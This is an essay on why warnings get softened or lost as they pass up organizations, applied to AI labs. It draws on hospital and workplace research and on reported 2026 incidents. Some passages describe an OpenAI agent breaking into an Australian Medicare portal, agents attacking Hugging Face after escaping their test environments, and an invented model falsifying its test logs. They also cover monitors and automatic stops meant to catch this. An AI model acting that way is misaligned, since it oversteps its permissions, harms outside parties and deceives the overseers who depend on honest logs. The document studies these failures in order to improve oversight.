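People who learn of a problem secondhand can also report it, which is useful because colleagues often know about a problem that the person closest to it is afraid to raise. According to Security Magazine, managers in the same provider's data were 47.7 percent more likely to substantiate secondhand reports than firsthand ones.

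Leaving out a name may not be enough to make people feel safe. In the survey behind *Healthcare Professionals' Culture Toward Reporting Errors in the Oncology Setting*, 28.4 percent of staff worried that someone would track them down even if they gave no details. Their worry is reasonable, because investigators can work out who must have known. If only one researcher ran a test, an unsigned report about it still identifies that researcher.

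Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tried a stronger protection at a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. They surveyed 2,245 workers by telephone about harassment by their direct supervisors. For some workers, the survey system recorded a random share of answers as complaints, whatever the worker had said. A supervisor who saw a complaint therefore could not tell whether the worker had made it.

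Giving workers deniability increased reports of physical harassment by 290 percent, from 1.5 percent of workers to nearly 6 percent. Reports of sexual harassment rose by 271 percent from 1.8 percent, and reports of threats rose by 45 percent from 9.9 percent. Removing the information that identified a worker's team, a weaker form of anonymity, did not increase reporting, and neither did building rapport first.

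The company can still calculate the true rate of reporting. Suppose the system records a random 20 percent of all answers as complaints, whatever the workers said, and 25 percent of the recorded answers are complaints. If *t* is the share of workers who really complained, then 0.2 + 0.8*t* = 0.25, so *t* is about 6 percent. But the company can't tell which complaints are real. An AI lab could use this method to learn how many employees have seen someone tone down a safety result, but not which result it was.

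### Protection and response

Anonymity and immunity reduce the risk of speaking up but do little for someone who thinks nobody will act. Evans, Berry and colleagues (2006), in *Attitudes and barriers to incident reporting*, surveyed 186 doctors and 587 nurses at six Australian hospitals whose reporting system gave people legal immunity. The most common barrier was lack of feedback, named by 57.7 percent of doctors and 61.8 percent of nurses. Fear of discipline was not a major barrier, though Evans and colleagues caution that some people may not have wanted to admit it.

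*Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting*, a review of 110 articles, found that fear of bad consequences was the most frequently mentioned barrier to reporting, with 161 of 748 mentions. These counts reflect what researchers write about as much as what stops people from reporting. In a smaller and more recent study, *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software*, hospital staff complained 19 times that reports rarely changed anything and 12 times about missing feedback, but only 7 times about blame or fear. These staff had all filed reports before, so the study would have missed people who were too frightened to report.

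The two problems probably vary by workplace, and many people face both. In *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses*, similar shares of nurses said that a no-blame policy (59.1 percent), anonymity or confidentiality (58.6 percent) and feedback (55.2 percent) would make them more likely to report an exposure.

If people speak up only when they expect more benefit than harm, an employee who is afraid and also doubts that reporting will change anything may need two remedies. Anonymity lowers the expected harm, and visible action on reports raises the expected benefit.

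*Evaluation of an intervention aimed at improving voluntary incident reporting in hospitals* (2007) compared ten Australian hospital units that received training, more ways to report and better feedback with ten that did not. Reporting in the wards rose by about 60 reports per 10,000 occupied bed days compared with the control units, and anonymous reports also increased. The trial can't show which of these changes worked, because they were introduced together, and the researchers did not assign the units at random. The increase in reporting also doesn't show that patients were safer.

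An organization can answer an anonymous report publicly, even though it can't reply privately to the sender. NASA publishes excerpts from reports in a monthly newsletter that typically gets more than 1.5 million reads a year. An AI lab could tell all its staff what it did about each warning, or why it did nothing.

### Triggers and audits that need no volunteer

When a fixed event triggers a report automatically, reporting doesn't depend on a person who might prefer to wait. Patient Safety Learning's *I'm going to Datix you* describes a hospital in Ottawa where software can create an incident record when, for example, a patient returns to the emergency department within three days. A clinician is then notified and decides whether the case needs investigation. Nobody has to accuse a colleague or find a polite way to raise the problem. Formal plans may have helped in a similar way in the Japanese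 business units that relied more on them, whose heads heard more bad news.

The limit has to be high enough to prevent frequent false alarms but low enough to catch real problems. Suppose the lab runs 50 different tests of 200 runs each on every new model, and in each test the model normally misbehaves once in 200 runs. If three bad runs in a test trigger a report to the chief executive, chance alone will produce about four false alarms per model. If the limit is five, there will be about one false alarm every six models, and the 12 falsified logs will still trigger a report. Either limit will miss problems that nobody thought to measure.

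People can also ignore a reporting trigger or define events so that it doesn't apply. *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined 15 cases of harm that hospitals had recorded and that federal or state rules required them to report to outside authorities. The hospitals had reported only five.

The inspector general's work also shows that an independent audit can find what internal reporting misses. For HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the office took harm events it had already identified for an earlier study and checked whether the hospitals' own systems had recorded them. The systems had missed 49 percent, down from 86 percent in a 2012 report. Often staff had not considered the event to be harm, or said that recording it was not standard practice. A hotline would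 not have helped in these cases, because people don't report something they see as normal.

HHS OIG also found that hospitals investigated few of the cases they did record, and even fewer led to improvements. More reporting alone would do little to ensure that reports are investigated and acted on.

Audits can be slow. The report on the hospitals' systems came out in July 2025, almost seven years after the harm, which TechTarget dates to October 2018. A company can learn from such an audit how much its other channels miss, but not in time to stop a release planned for next week. Auditors who depend on reports from the people they audit can also be misled. Managers of the state IT projects that Keil and colleagues studied hid a good deal from their oversight board.

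### What managers stand to lose

Friebel and Raith quote management writers who warn that a manager who is bypassed may resent it and consider the employee disrespectful. In an earlier version of their paper, *Strategic Recruiting and the Chain of Command* (2000), they note that complaints often come from the bypassed manager rather than the senior one. If a chain of command existed mainly to spare senior people from too much information, they should be the ones complaining.

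Friebel and Raith offer another explanation. Suppose a weak manager keeps the job only if a project succeeds, which happens 40 percent of the time with a strong subordinate and 30 percent with a weak one. If subordinates can talk only to the manager, the manager does better by hiring the strong one. But if subordinates can talk to top management, a strong subordinate can show that she would do the manager's job better and replace the manager. If half of these messages get through, the manager keeps the job only 20 percent of the time with a strong subordinate, compared with 30 percent with a weak one. In this example, the manager prefers the weak subordinate once more than a quarter of the messages get through.

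Open communication can therefore lead insecure managers to hire weaker people or stop training good ones. A strict chain of command prevents this by making strong subordinates less of a threat. In the model, completely open communication can be best only if top management has some control over hiring, the company's future output matters more than its present output, or openness has benefits besides exposing weak managers.

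The argument is weaker against a channel for safety results than against one for complaints about bosses, because safety results can give early warning of danger. The argument is also mainly theoretical. Friebel and Raith support it with quotations and a survey in which only 9 percent of 305 firms let subordinates formally appraise their managers, but firms could have avoided such appraisals for other reasons.

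In the model, a bypass channel is less likely to lead to worse hiring if managers receive severance when they lose their job despite good results, because they then have less to fear from strong subordinates. Closer oversight of whom they hire also helps, not by reducing that fear but by making it riskier for them to choose weak subordinates. A lab could also limit the channel to test results and exclude judgments of managers. Managers would still face some threat, because a report that an AI system falsified its logs may also reveal that the team lead knew and said nothing.

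## Growth and internal reporting at AI labs

The invented lab has six layers. It is hard to find out how many a real lab has, but headcounts are easier to find. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which took the figures from the company's filing to go public. Its headcount doubled about every eight months over that period. Earlier growth was just as fast. *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* (Pasricha, 2023) reported that Anthropic had grown from 85 people to 300 since the start of that year, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, from 375 to 770 since February.

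Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who spent about a year at OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that the company had grown in that time from a little over 1,000 people to over 3,000. He thought that growing so fast breaks a company's communication and reporting structures, among other things. But he also said that executives regularly joined discussions on Slack, the chat service the company used for nearly everything. A researcher could have replied to a senior leader there directly, so an organization chart may overstate how many people her news had to pass through.

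The number of layers at these companies is not public, so outsiders cannot say how many times a warning must be passed up before it reaches the head of the lab. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the top of the company, where a trust with no financial stake in the company elects most of the directors, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, is also a director. A warning that reaches Amodei must be passed on once more to reach the rest of the board. At Google DeepMind, the chain continues past the head of the lab to the chief executive of Alphabet, its parent company.

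As a rough estimate, if every manager at Anthropic had seven direct reports, growing from 940 to 5,300 people would have added only one layer, taking the total from five to six. It would also have raised the number of managers from about 130 to about 760, so more than 600 of them would have taken up their posts within 21 months.

Even if the true span is not seven, at least 4,360 of the 5,300 employees, or 82 percent, joined after the end of 2024. None of them can have worked under their present manager at Anthropic for more than 21 months.

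### New managers and added layers

While a lab is growing this fast, its many new managers will therefore probably keep more bad news from reaching the top than its extra layer does. If 80 percent of important news gets through each handover, adding a fifth handover cuts the share that reaches the top from 41 to 33 percent. With only four handovers, a drop from 80 to 76 percent at each one would also cut it to 33 percent.

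There are good reasons to expect a drop at least that large. In the older field studies, trust was the personal factor most consistently linked to honest reports, and trust takes time to build. Employees also bring fears about bosses from earlier jobs, and a new manager has had little chance to dispel them. Managers, in turn, need time to learn whose warnings are reliable. A team lead who has worked with a researcher for three years knows whether she raises false alarms, while one who arrived last month has to guess.

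New managers could also make it easier for staff to report bad news. They did not design the projects they inherit, so they have less reason to take criticism personally. Some will have worked with their staff at another company. I still think new managers probably hinder reporting more than they help it, but nobody has measured this at an AI lab.

A lab could use its own test logs to check whether unfamiliarity between colleagues impedes bad news more than added layers of management do. For each serious finding, it would record how long the news took to reach each level, how serious it sounded there, and how long each sender and recipient had worked together. Reorganizations would be especially useful because they often give people a new manager without changing the number of managers above them. If news slows down after such a change, unfamiliarity is probably the cause. The prediction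 would be wrong if people with a new manager reported as promptly and fully as before, while much of the news was lost at each added layer even among people who knew one another well.

### Problems that no rule requires anyone to report

When a rule sets when staff must report a problem, they don't have to decide whether they know enough to report it. Without such a rule, each person in the chain can reasonably wait a little longer, so the problem should reach the top later than an equally serious one that the rules cover.

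The best-documented case began on June 19, 2026, Australian time. An OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) was researching medical spending when it hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards. It retrieved non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs what followed, mostly from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

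| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team has a written record of the breach | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's cybersecurity team reads the email | 84 |
| September 15 | The team confirms the flaw in the portal | 88 |
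| About September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

For up to 54 days of the 83-day delay, nobody at OpenAI seems to have known about the breach, so nobody could have withheld it. The evidence was in the company's logs, but it was found only in a review of billions of training and test runs. A rule about what people must report would not have shortened this part of the delay. Only a monitor that checked the logs as they came in could have done so.

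During the other 29 days, OpenAI's security team knew about the breach but Services Australia did not. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that "we wanted to understand more of the facts" before speaking to those affected, and that the company had since learned to inform people "even with partial information" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). Detert and Edmondson found that individual employees similarly believed they needed solid data before they could speak up. OpenAI now notifies affected parties immediately and sends updates as it learns more, according to Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). A representative of Anthropic told the same hearing that it would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner",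 but this was hypothetical because Anthropic had found no such breach of an Australian government system.

### Who knew at OpenAI

The released documents show that OpenAI's security team knew about the incident by August 12, but they don't show when anyone more senior found out. The late report to Australia is therefore not evidence that anyone withheld the news from OpenAI's executives. *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026) describes an incident that "the company didn't know about for months", which fits the first 54 days but doesn't clarify the period after that.

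Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, in September. Marles later said that Altman had not mentioned the breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which cites the Guardian. It is unclear whether they met before or after OpenAI emailed Services Australia. Altman may not have known about the breach, may have wanted to wait for the facts, as Kwon said the company did, or may have assumed that the agency would pass the news on. If executives took part in the decision to wait, internal reporting worked well enough, and the delay was in telling people outside the company. OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have handled its response better.

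The documents contain more detail about the government's own chain of command. The email arrived at an address for public tips at 2:42 on a Thursday morning, and nobody read it until the team's daily check of that inbox on Friday afternoon. On Monday, before the team had confirmed anything, the agency's head of cybersecurity gave other technology executives "an initial heads-up" about a potential vulnerability. So at least one official passed on incomplete bad news promptly. The news still didn't reach the prime minister's office until about Saturday, four days after the team had confirmed the flaw.

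The wording of the email may have added to this delay. It described a "security vulnerability" and said that an OpenAI model had found and used it. But people who check such an inbox expect outsiders to report weaknesses, and may not be looking for a company's admission that its own system has broken in. The agency treated the message as a report of a flaw to verify. Kwon agreed at the hearing that without the email, Services Australia might never have discovered the breach.

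### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

An incident at OpenAI in July is closer to a case of a warning getting lost inside the company. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models. Deccan Chronicle's *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, citing Reuters, reports that the attack lasted days and that OpenAI did not notice it until well after others had contained it. The article describes company officials as "caught unawares".

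Yet in the weeks before the attack, the models had already used security holes to get out of their test environments, and OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs" of this, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarizes the company's technical report. The difference between missing a sign and failing to act on one matters for the study of upward distortion. If nobody saw the signs, there was no news to pass on. If an engineer saw them and thought they were a minor fault in the test, the news went no further than that engineer. If the engineer told a manager who did nothing, it reached the manager and went no further.

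Outside reviewers did not settle this. OpenAI asked two independent research firms, METR and Redwood Research, to analyze only the part of the incident from July 7 to July 13 (Fortune, 2026). Their 91-page analysis therefore covers the agents' behavior in that week and largely omits the signs from earlier weeks. OpenAI's own 37-page report is the only full account of the period before the attack. Fortune (2026) later reported that critics were still asking why OpenAI had not stopped the test and paused training after its early discoveries. Alabama's attorney general has opened an investigation into OpenAI, which might answer that question if investigators obtain internal messages.

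By July 24, OpenAI was telling reporters that the board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing a review of the Hugging Face attack (Fortune, 2026), so some directors knew about the attack within two weeks. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing earlier runs after that attack, but we can't tell from this when the directors heard about the breach.

### Testing the prediction about triggers

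OpenAI seems to have had few fixed rules for such events. In early September, it confirmed another incident, which involved a German wiki. OpenAI had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, but the code's reporting deadlines don't apply to events of that kind (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). Less than two weeks later, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents. It was also introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*; Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). *Misalignment* here means that an AI system does things its users did not intend.

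This evidence fits the prediction but doesn't confirm it, because there is nothing to compare the late reports with. OpenAI might have taken 29 days even with a reporting rule. Some of the American hospitals that the health department's inspector general examined had such a rule and still did not report.

To test the prediction, a lab would need four dates for each incident: when it happened, when an employee first knew, when an executive first knew, and when the company told those affected. The time between the second and third dates is how long the news took to reach an executive. If that time is no shorter for incidents with a fixed trigger than for equally serious incidents without one, the prediction is wrong. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about misalignment incidents, so it may already have enough cases for a comparison. Outsiders do not know when an executive first learned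 of any of these incidents.

OpenAI's new rule about immediate notification also allows a comparison of before and after, but only if delays are measured from when someone discovers the incident. If they were measured from when the incident happened, recent incidents would seem to be discovered sooner even if nothing had improved. In December, an incident from October can't have gone unnoticed for more than about two months, whereas one from the previous November could have gone unnoticed for a year. OpenAI is reviewing runs back to November 2025, so it will keep finding old incidents for some time.

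### Softening before a release

Deadlines may also change how people word bad news. A week before a release, a warning could force hundreds of colleagues to change their plans, so a researcher who speaks up takes more risk than usual. Stopping a dangerous release is also most beneficial then, but most of the benefit goes to the public and not to her. A softened report is tempting because it lets her say that she raised the matter without delaying the release.

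The prediction is that staff will describe the same finding more mildly, relative to the raw result, shortly before a planned release than they would months earlier. Feynman saw standards slip at NASA while engineers struggled to keep up with the flight schedule, but he was describing how people judged the shuttle's parts, which is not quite the same as how they reported on them.

A lab could test whether bad news is softened more just before a release by having independent raters score the seriousness of each raw finding and of every report about it, without knowing the release date. The difference between the two scores would measure softening. Raters would also need to score good news, because hurried people write shorter reports about everything, and only a larger change for bad news than for good news would suggest softening. The lab would need about 175 findings from the week before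 a release and 175 from earlier to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a modest difference (0.3 standard deviations).

Postponed releases would make the test stronger. If a launch date slips by a month for commercial reasons, findings that staff would have reported in the final week are instead reported five weeks before the release. If those reports are blunter than final-week reports usually are, deadlines probably soften what staff report. The prediction fails if they are just as mild, or if reports are softened equally all year.

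OpenAI's disclosures are of little help here. Both the Medicare breach and the Hugging Face attack happened during training or testing, and the published accounts don't link any softened report to a release date.

### What California requires

AI labs already had some formal ways to raise concerns before these incidents. In 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which includes an anonymous hotline. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for handling dangerous capabilities, Anthropic promised that staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy to the officer in charge of it. It also promised a way to take reports about that officer to the board.

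California has since made part of this compulsory. Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies its strictest rules to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must give employees who work on the risk of serious incidents a way to report dangers anonymously. They must send the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with their officers and directors, but not with anyone accused in the report.

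On paper this is a well-designed bypass channel. It combines anonymity with regular feedback, and the directors hear of the report whatever the research director thinks of it. But quarterly briefings can come too late. If the researcher reported the falsified logs a week before the release, and the directors received only the required briefings, the chance of a briefing before the release would be about 1 in 13. A company may tell its directors sooner.

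The law also requires an employee to believe in good faith that the company is breaking the law's safety rules or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The researcher doesn't know why the model falsified its logs, so she might reasonably doubt that 12 runs qualify, and might therefore not use the channel.

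Separately, developers have to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The trigger is fixed, but most of the incidents it covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. A model deceiving its developer to escape its controls also counts, if the deception raises the risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The researcher's test was designed to provoke false reports, so her result would not count. The Medicare breach probably wouldn't either, since it injured nobody and the agent was not deceiving OpenAI to get around its monitoring. Rules like these leave early warnings to people's judgment. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they would welcome it.

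### Automatic stops and outside assessors

OpenAI has shifted some of the work of detecting problems from people to automated systems. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, sets out safeguards from training to public release and includes a section on disclosing incidents. The company now monitors its models in most internal and external uses, including every internal use that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). It trains models without internet access, and the job stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

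An automatic stop works like a fixed trigger, because a team whose training run has halted will have to explain why. The company can also cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but someone has to decide to give that order, so this safeguard still depends on how quickly that person learns of the problem.

Required paperwork can have a similar effect. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued in September that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning of their most advanced models. If training cannot continue without the document, staying silent is no longer easy. People can still soften what they write. OpenAI also calls the full version of this idea an aspiration.

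Outsiders can look for what the documents leave out. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as organizations that will evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring on site. Their protocols cover talking with employees, handling disputes and publishing results. An assessor who talks to a researcher hears the news from her rather than through her managers. The usefulness of this access depends on what the company lets assessors examine, as the one-week limit on the Hugging Face review showed.

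What assessors learn also depends on what they look for. If they only confirm that a reporting process exists, they will learn little about how bad news is distorted on its way up. They would learn much more by sampling serious findings from the test logs and asking what the chief executive heard about each one, and when.

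## Safety teams as carriers of bad news

A lab's *safety team* is the staff whose job is to find, measure or reduce the dangers of its models. It is a good place to start for an assessor who wants to know what the lab's chief executive never heard. The researcher who found the 12 falsified logs works on such a team. Most research on bad news at work covers people in other jobs, such as nurses, salespeople and project managers. Her position differs from theirs in ways that could make her either more or less frank.

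### How safety work differs

Safety researchers usually report problems with other people's work, and the lab pays them to find those problems. This makes bad news less embarrassing for them to report than a delay is for a project manager, who is usually admitting a problem with their own work. The news is no less embarrassing for the colleagues who trained the model. Safety researchers lose this advantage when the fault is in something their own team built, such as a monitor that has been missing falsified logs for months.

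Safety findings can also delay a product, and the evidence for them is often uncertain because the harm hasn't happened yet. Suppose a researcher reports anything that has at least a one-in-five chance of being a real fault, which is sensible if missing one could be disastrous. If her findings are all close to that threshold, about four in five of her warnings will be false alarms, and there is about a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵) that her first five will all be false alarms. Her managers may then stop listening to her, even though she has done what they should want.

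The people she warns also control her team's budget, computing power and influence. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern at Meta, Google and Twitter in which executives hire idealistic people to build safeguards, then lose interest and cut the team's funding. When staff protest publicly, the company breaks up the team and declares safety everyone's responsibility. This is a journalist's summary of a few prominent cases, but safety staff at AI labs know these stories.

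OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, who had led its work on catastrophic risks, to another role in 2024. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* quotes a former senior employee as saying that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role there "who was empowered at all". If that is true, the rest of the safety staff had good reason to think their warnings would change little.

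### What the five beliefs predict

Detert and Edmondson described five unspoken beliefs about speaking up. They were not writing about AI labs, but in a lab each belief would hold back a different kind of warning.

A researcher who believes she needs solid data before reporting a problem will hold back early and ambiguous warnings. The rarer the problem, the longer she will wait. Suppose she reports a behavior only after seeing it three times. She will need 50 runs on average if it occurs in 6 percent of runs, as the falsified logs did, and 3,000 if it occurs once in 1,000 runs. At 200 runs a day, the common behavior would take a few hours to report and the rare one 15 days. Executives would hear about common faults long before rare ones, and a rare fault can still do a lot of damage in a model that millions of people use.

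Some people also think they need a solution before they speak up. This could indefinitely delay warnings about the most advanced AI models because, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), researchers have found no technical solution for controlling them.

The belief that bosses take criticism personally should matter most when the boss designed the thing that failed. If so, safety staff will report faults in another team's model faster than equally serious faults in a test or monitor that their own team lead created.

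Staff who believe they must not bypass their boss will avoid directors and outside assessors, even if company policy lets them speak to both. Leopold Aschenbrenner's story could strengthen that belief. OpenAI fired him in 2024, reportedly for leaking. He says the company had earlier reprimanded him for showing board members a memo about its poor security. The blogger thezvi summarizes his account in *OpenAI #8* and cautions that it is only one side of the story.

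At a company that does nearly everything on Slack, most comments have an audience, so someone anxious not to embarrass the boss will raise a concern in a private message, where nobody else can notice if the boss ignores it. Publishing research risks embarrassing the whole company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked in OpenAI's governance division until 2024, told Fortune (2024) about a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on risks. He also thought that the communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what the company considered appropriate to publish. He was describing news leaving the company, but researchers often write up the same result for publication and for their managers, and those who expect to soften the paper may soften the internal report too.

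Employees at AI labs may be more afraid than those elsewhere that speaking up will harm their careers, because they can own very valuable shares in the company and only a few companies do this kind of work. If so, the number of concerns they raise should fall shortly before their shares vest, which is when the shares become theirs to keep. A lab could check this by comparing the dates of reports with vesting dates, which are unrelated to how dangerous a model is.

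### Reasons to expect more frankness

Safety staff also have reasons to speak up that most employees lack. If a nurse or salesperson doesn't mention a problem, their manager may not have expected them to notice it. But a safety researcher who reports nothing for months looks as if she isn't doing her job. This might even lead some safety staff to exaggerate, since a team that finds alarming problems can more easily justify its budget. Executives who suspect this will discount the team's reports, including the honest ones.

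Many safety staff also care a great deal about the outcome. In the earlier example of weighing benefit against harm, an employee with a 10 percent chance of changing anything stayed silent. But someone who thinks the change could prevent a catastrophe might value it ten times as highly, and would then speak up despite the low odds.

Commitment to the mission can also be a reason to keep quiet. Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, before resigning in September 2026. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026), Coxon describes Anthropic's staff as aware of the risks but "locked in a race to get there first", because they think no rival would be as responsible. People who believe this may worry that delaying their own lab with a warning will help a more careless one.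 They may also save their influence for a more important dispute.

Outside job offers reduce the harm a boss can do to a researcher. Researchers do move between labs, as Coxon did from OpenAI to Anthropic and Tomek Korbak did from Anthropic to OpenAI. But a good offer also makes it easier to leave without arguing first. The people with the most offers may be the best placed to warn bluntly, so a lab that ignores them could lose its frankest staff first.

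Open discussion inside a lab should help too. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in the fall of 2026. In their letter to its safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that until then, "We could raise safety concerns and disagree openly." They had little reason to flatter the company, although praising its earlier culture makes the change they describe look worse.

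### Exit agreements and the Right to Warn

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After the news site Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI said it was removing some of the harsher terms. The agreements applied to people who were leaving and did not stop anyone from telling a manager about a bad test result. But because of them, former employees' silence before 2024 is poor evidence that they were satisfied.

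In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat printed in full. They objected that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risks. The signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously, which suggests they feared consequences inside the company as well as legal trouble after leaving it.

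Platformer observed that the signatories offered few details. The only specific complaint that Kokotajlo, one of the organizers, made to the *New York Times* was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied the claim. The confidentiality agreements could explain why the signatories were vague, but so could a lack of specific incidents to report.

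### The July letter and the resignations

Two years later, in July 2026, many more people signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to deliberately pace automated AI development. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed it that month, and in September Nolan put the number at more than 1,300.

Korbak and colleagues write that 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI. The company had over 3,000 employees a year earlier, so unless it has shrunk, at most about 13 percent of its staff signed. The rest include people who disagreed, people who never considered signing and people who agreed but were afraid to sign, and nobody outside the company knows how many there were of each.

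Signing the letter also took less courage than warning about a particular product. Each signatory joined more than a thousand others, and they were asking a government to act rather than accusing a boss of a mistake.

Coxon's resignation in September was more confrontational. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. He asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway", challenging their sense of futility more than their fear. But Coxon worked on training models, so his case is weak evidence of how labs treat the people they hire to find dangers.

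Two current members of Anthropic's safety staff gave more informative replies. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that at AI developers, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

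So at least some safety staff can say very alarming things in public while still employed. But if Marks is right, their superiors already believe those things. The invented researcher has to tell her superiors that the model they plan to release next week falsified its logs, which is harder because somebody would have to change a plan. A lab could be very open about the dangers of AI in general and still be slow to hear about a fault in its own product.

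Other staff have resigned publicly. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reports at least four prominent departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in a single week in February, including that of Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic. *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (LampLighter, 2026), a post on the discussion site Drudge Retort, reports that David Robinson, who worked on safety at OpenAI, quit in early October because he thought the company was not taking enough care.

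A lab with more such resignations could be one where people speak less freely. Suppose 100 people at each of two labs are worried about a model. At one lab, 90 tell their managers, who act on it, and 2 resign in public. At the other, 30 tell their managers, nothing happens, and 10 resign in public. Outsiders would hear much more from the second lab, even though far fewer people there had raised their concerns internally.

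### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired Korbak, Balesni and Wang. Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside research firm that examined it. Wang was a program manager on the safety team, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. All three dispute the reasons they say the company gave them:

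| Employee | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the employee | The employee's response |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that the company was still developing |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations | He removed sensitive details before sharing anything and checked with his managers |
| Wang | Accessing an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported an accidental click within minutes |

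OpenAI, however, says an investigation found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports. The company told NPR that they did so more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) also quotes a memo to staff in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but did not give specific reasons.

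Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and earlier disputes like this one don't help much. In February, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", according to the radio station KFGO. Raising concerns is part of a safety employee's job, so almost anyone the company dismisses from a safety team, for any reason, will have raised some. To find evidence of retaliation, an investigator would have to check whether the company was more likely to dismiss staff who raised many serious concerns than colleagues who raised few, for similar conduct.

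Most of the dispute is about talking to people outside the company, so the dismissals don't show that OpenAI punishes people for telling their managers bad news. Charlie Bullock, a policy expert at the research group LawAI, says California protects employees who disclose wrongdoing to the government or inside their company, but not those who disclose it to private organizations or the press. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him and concludes that the three dismissed employees would probably not qualify legally as whistleblowers.

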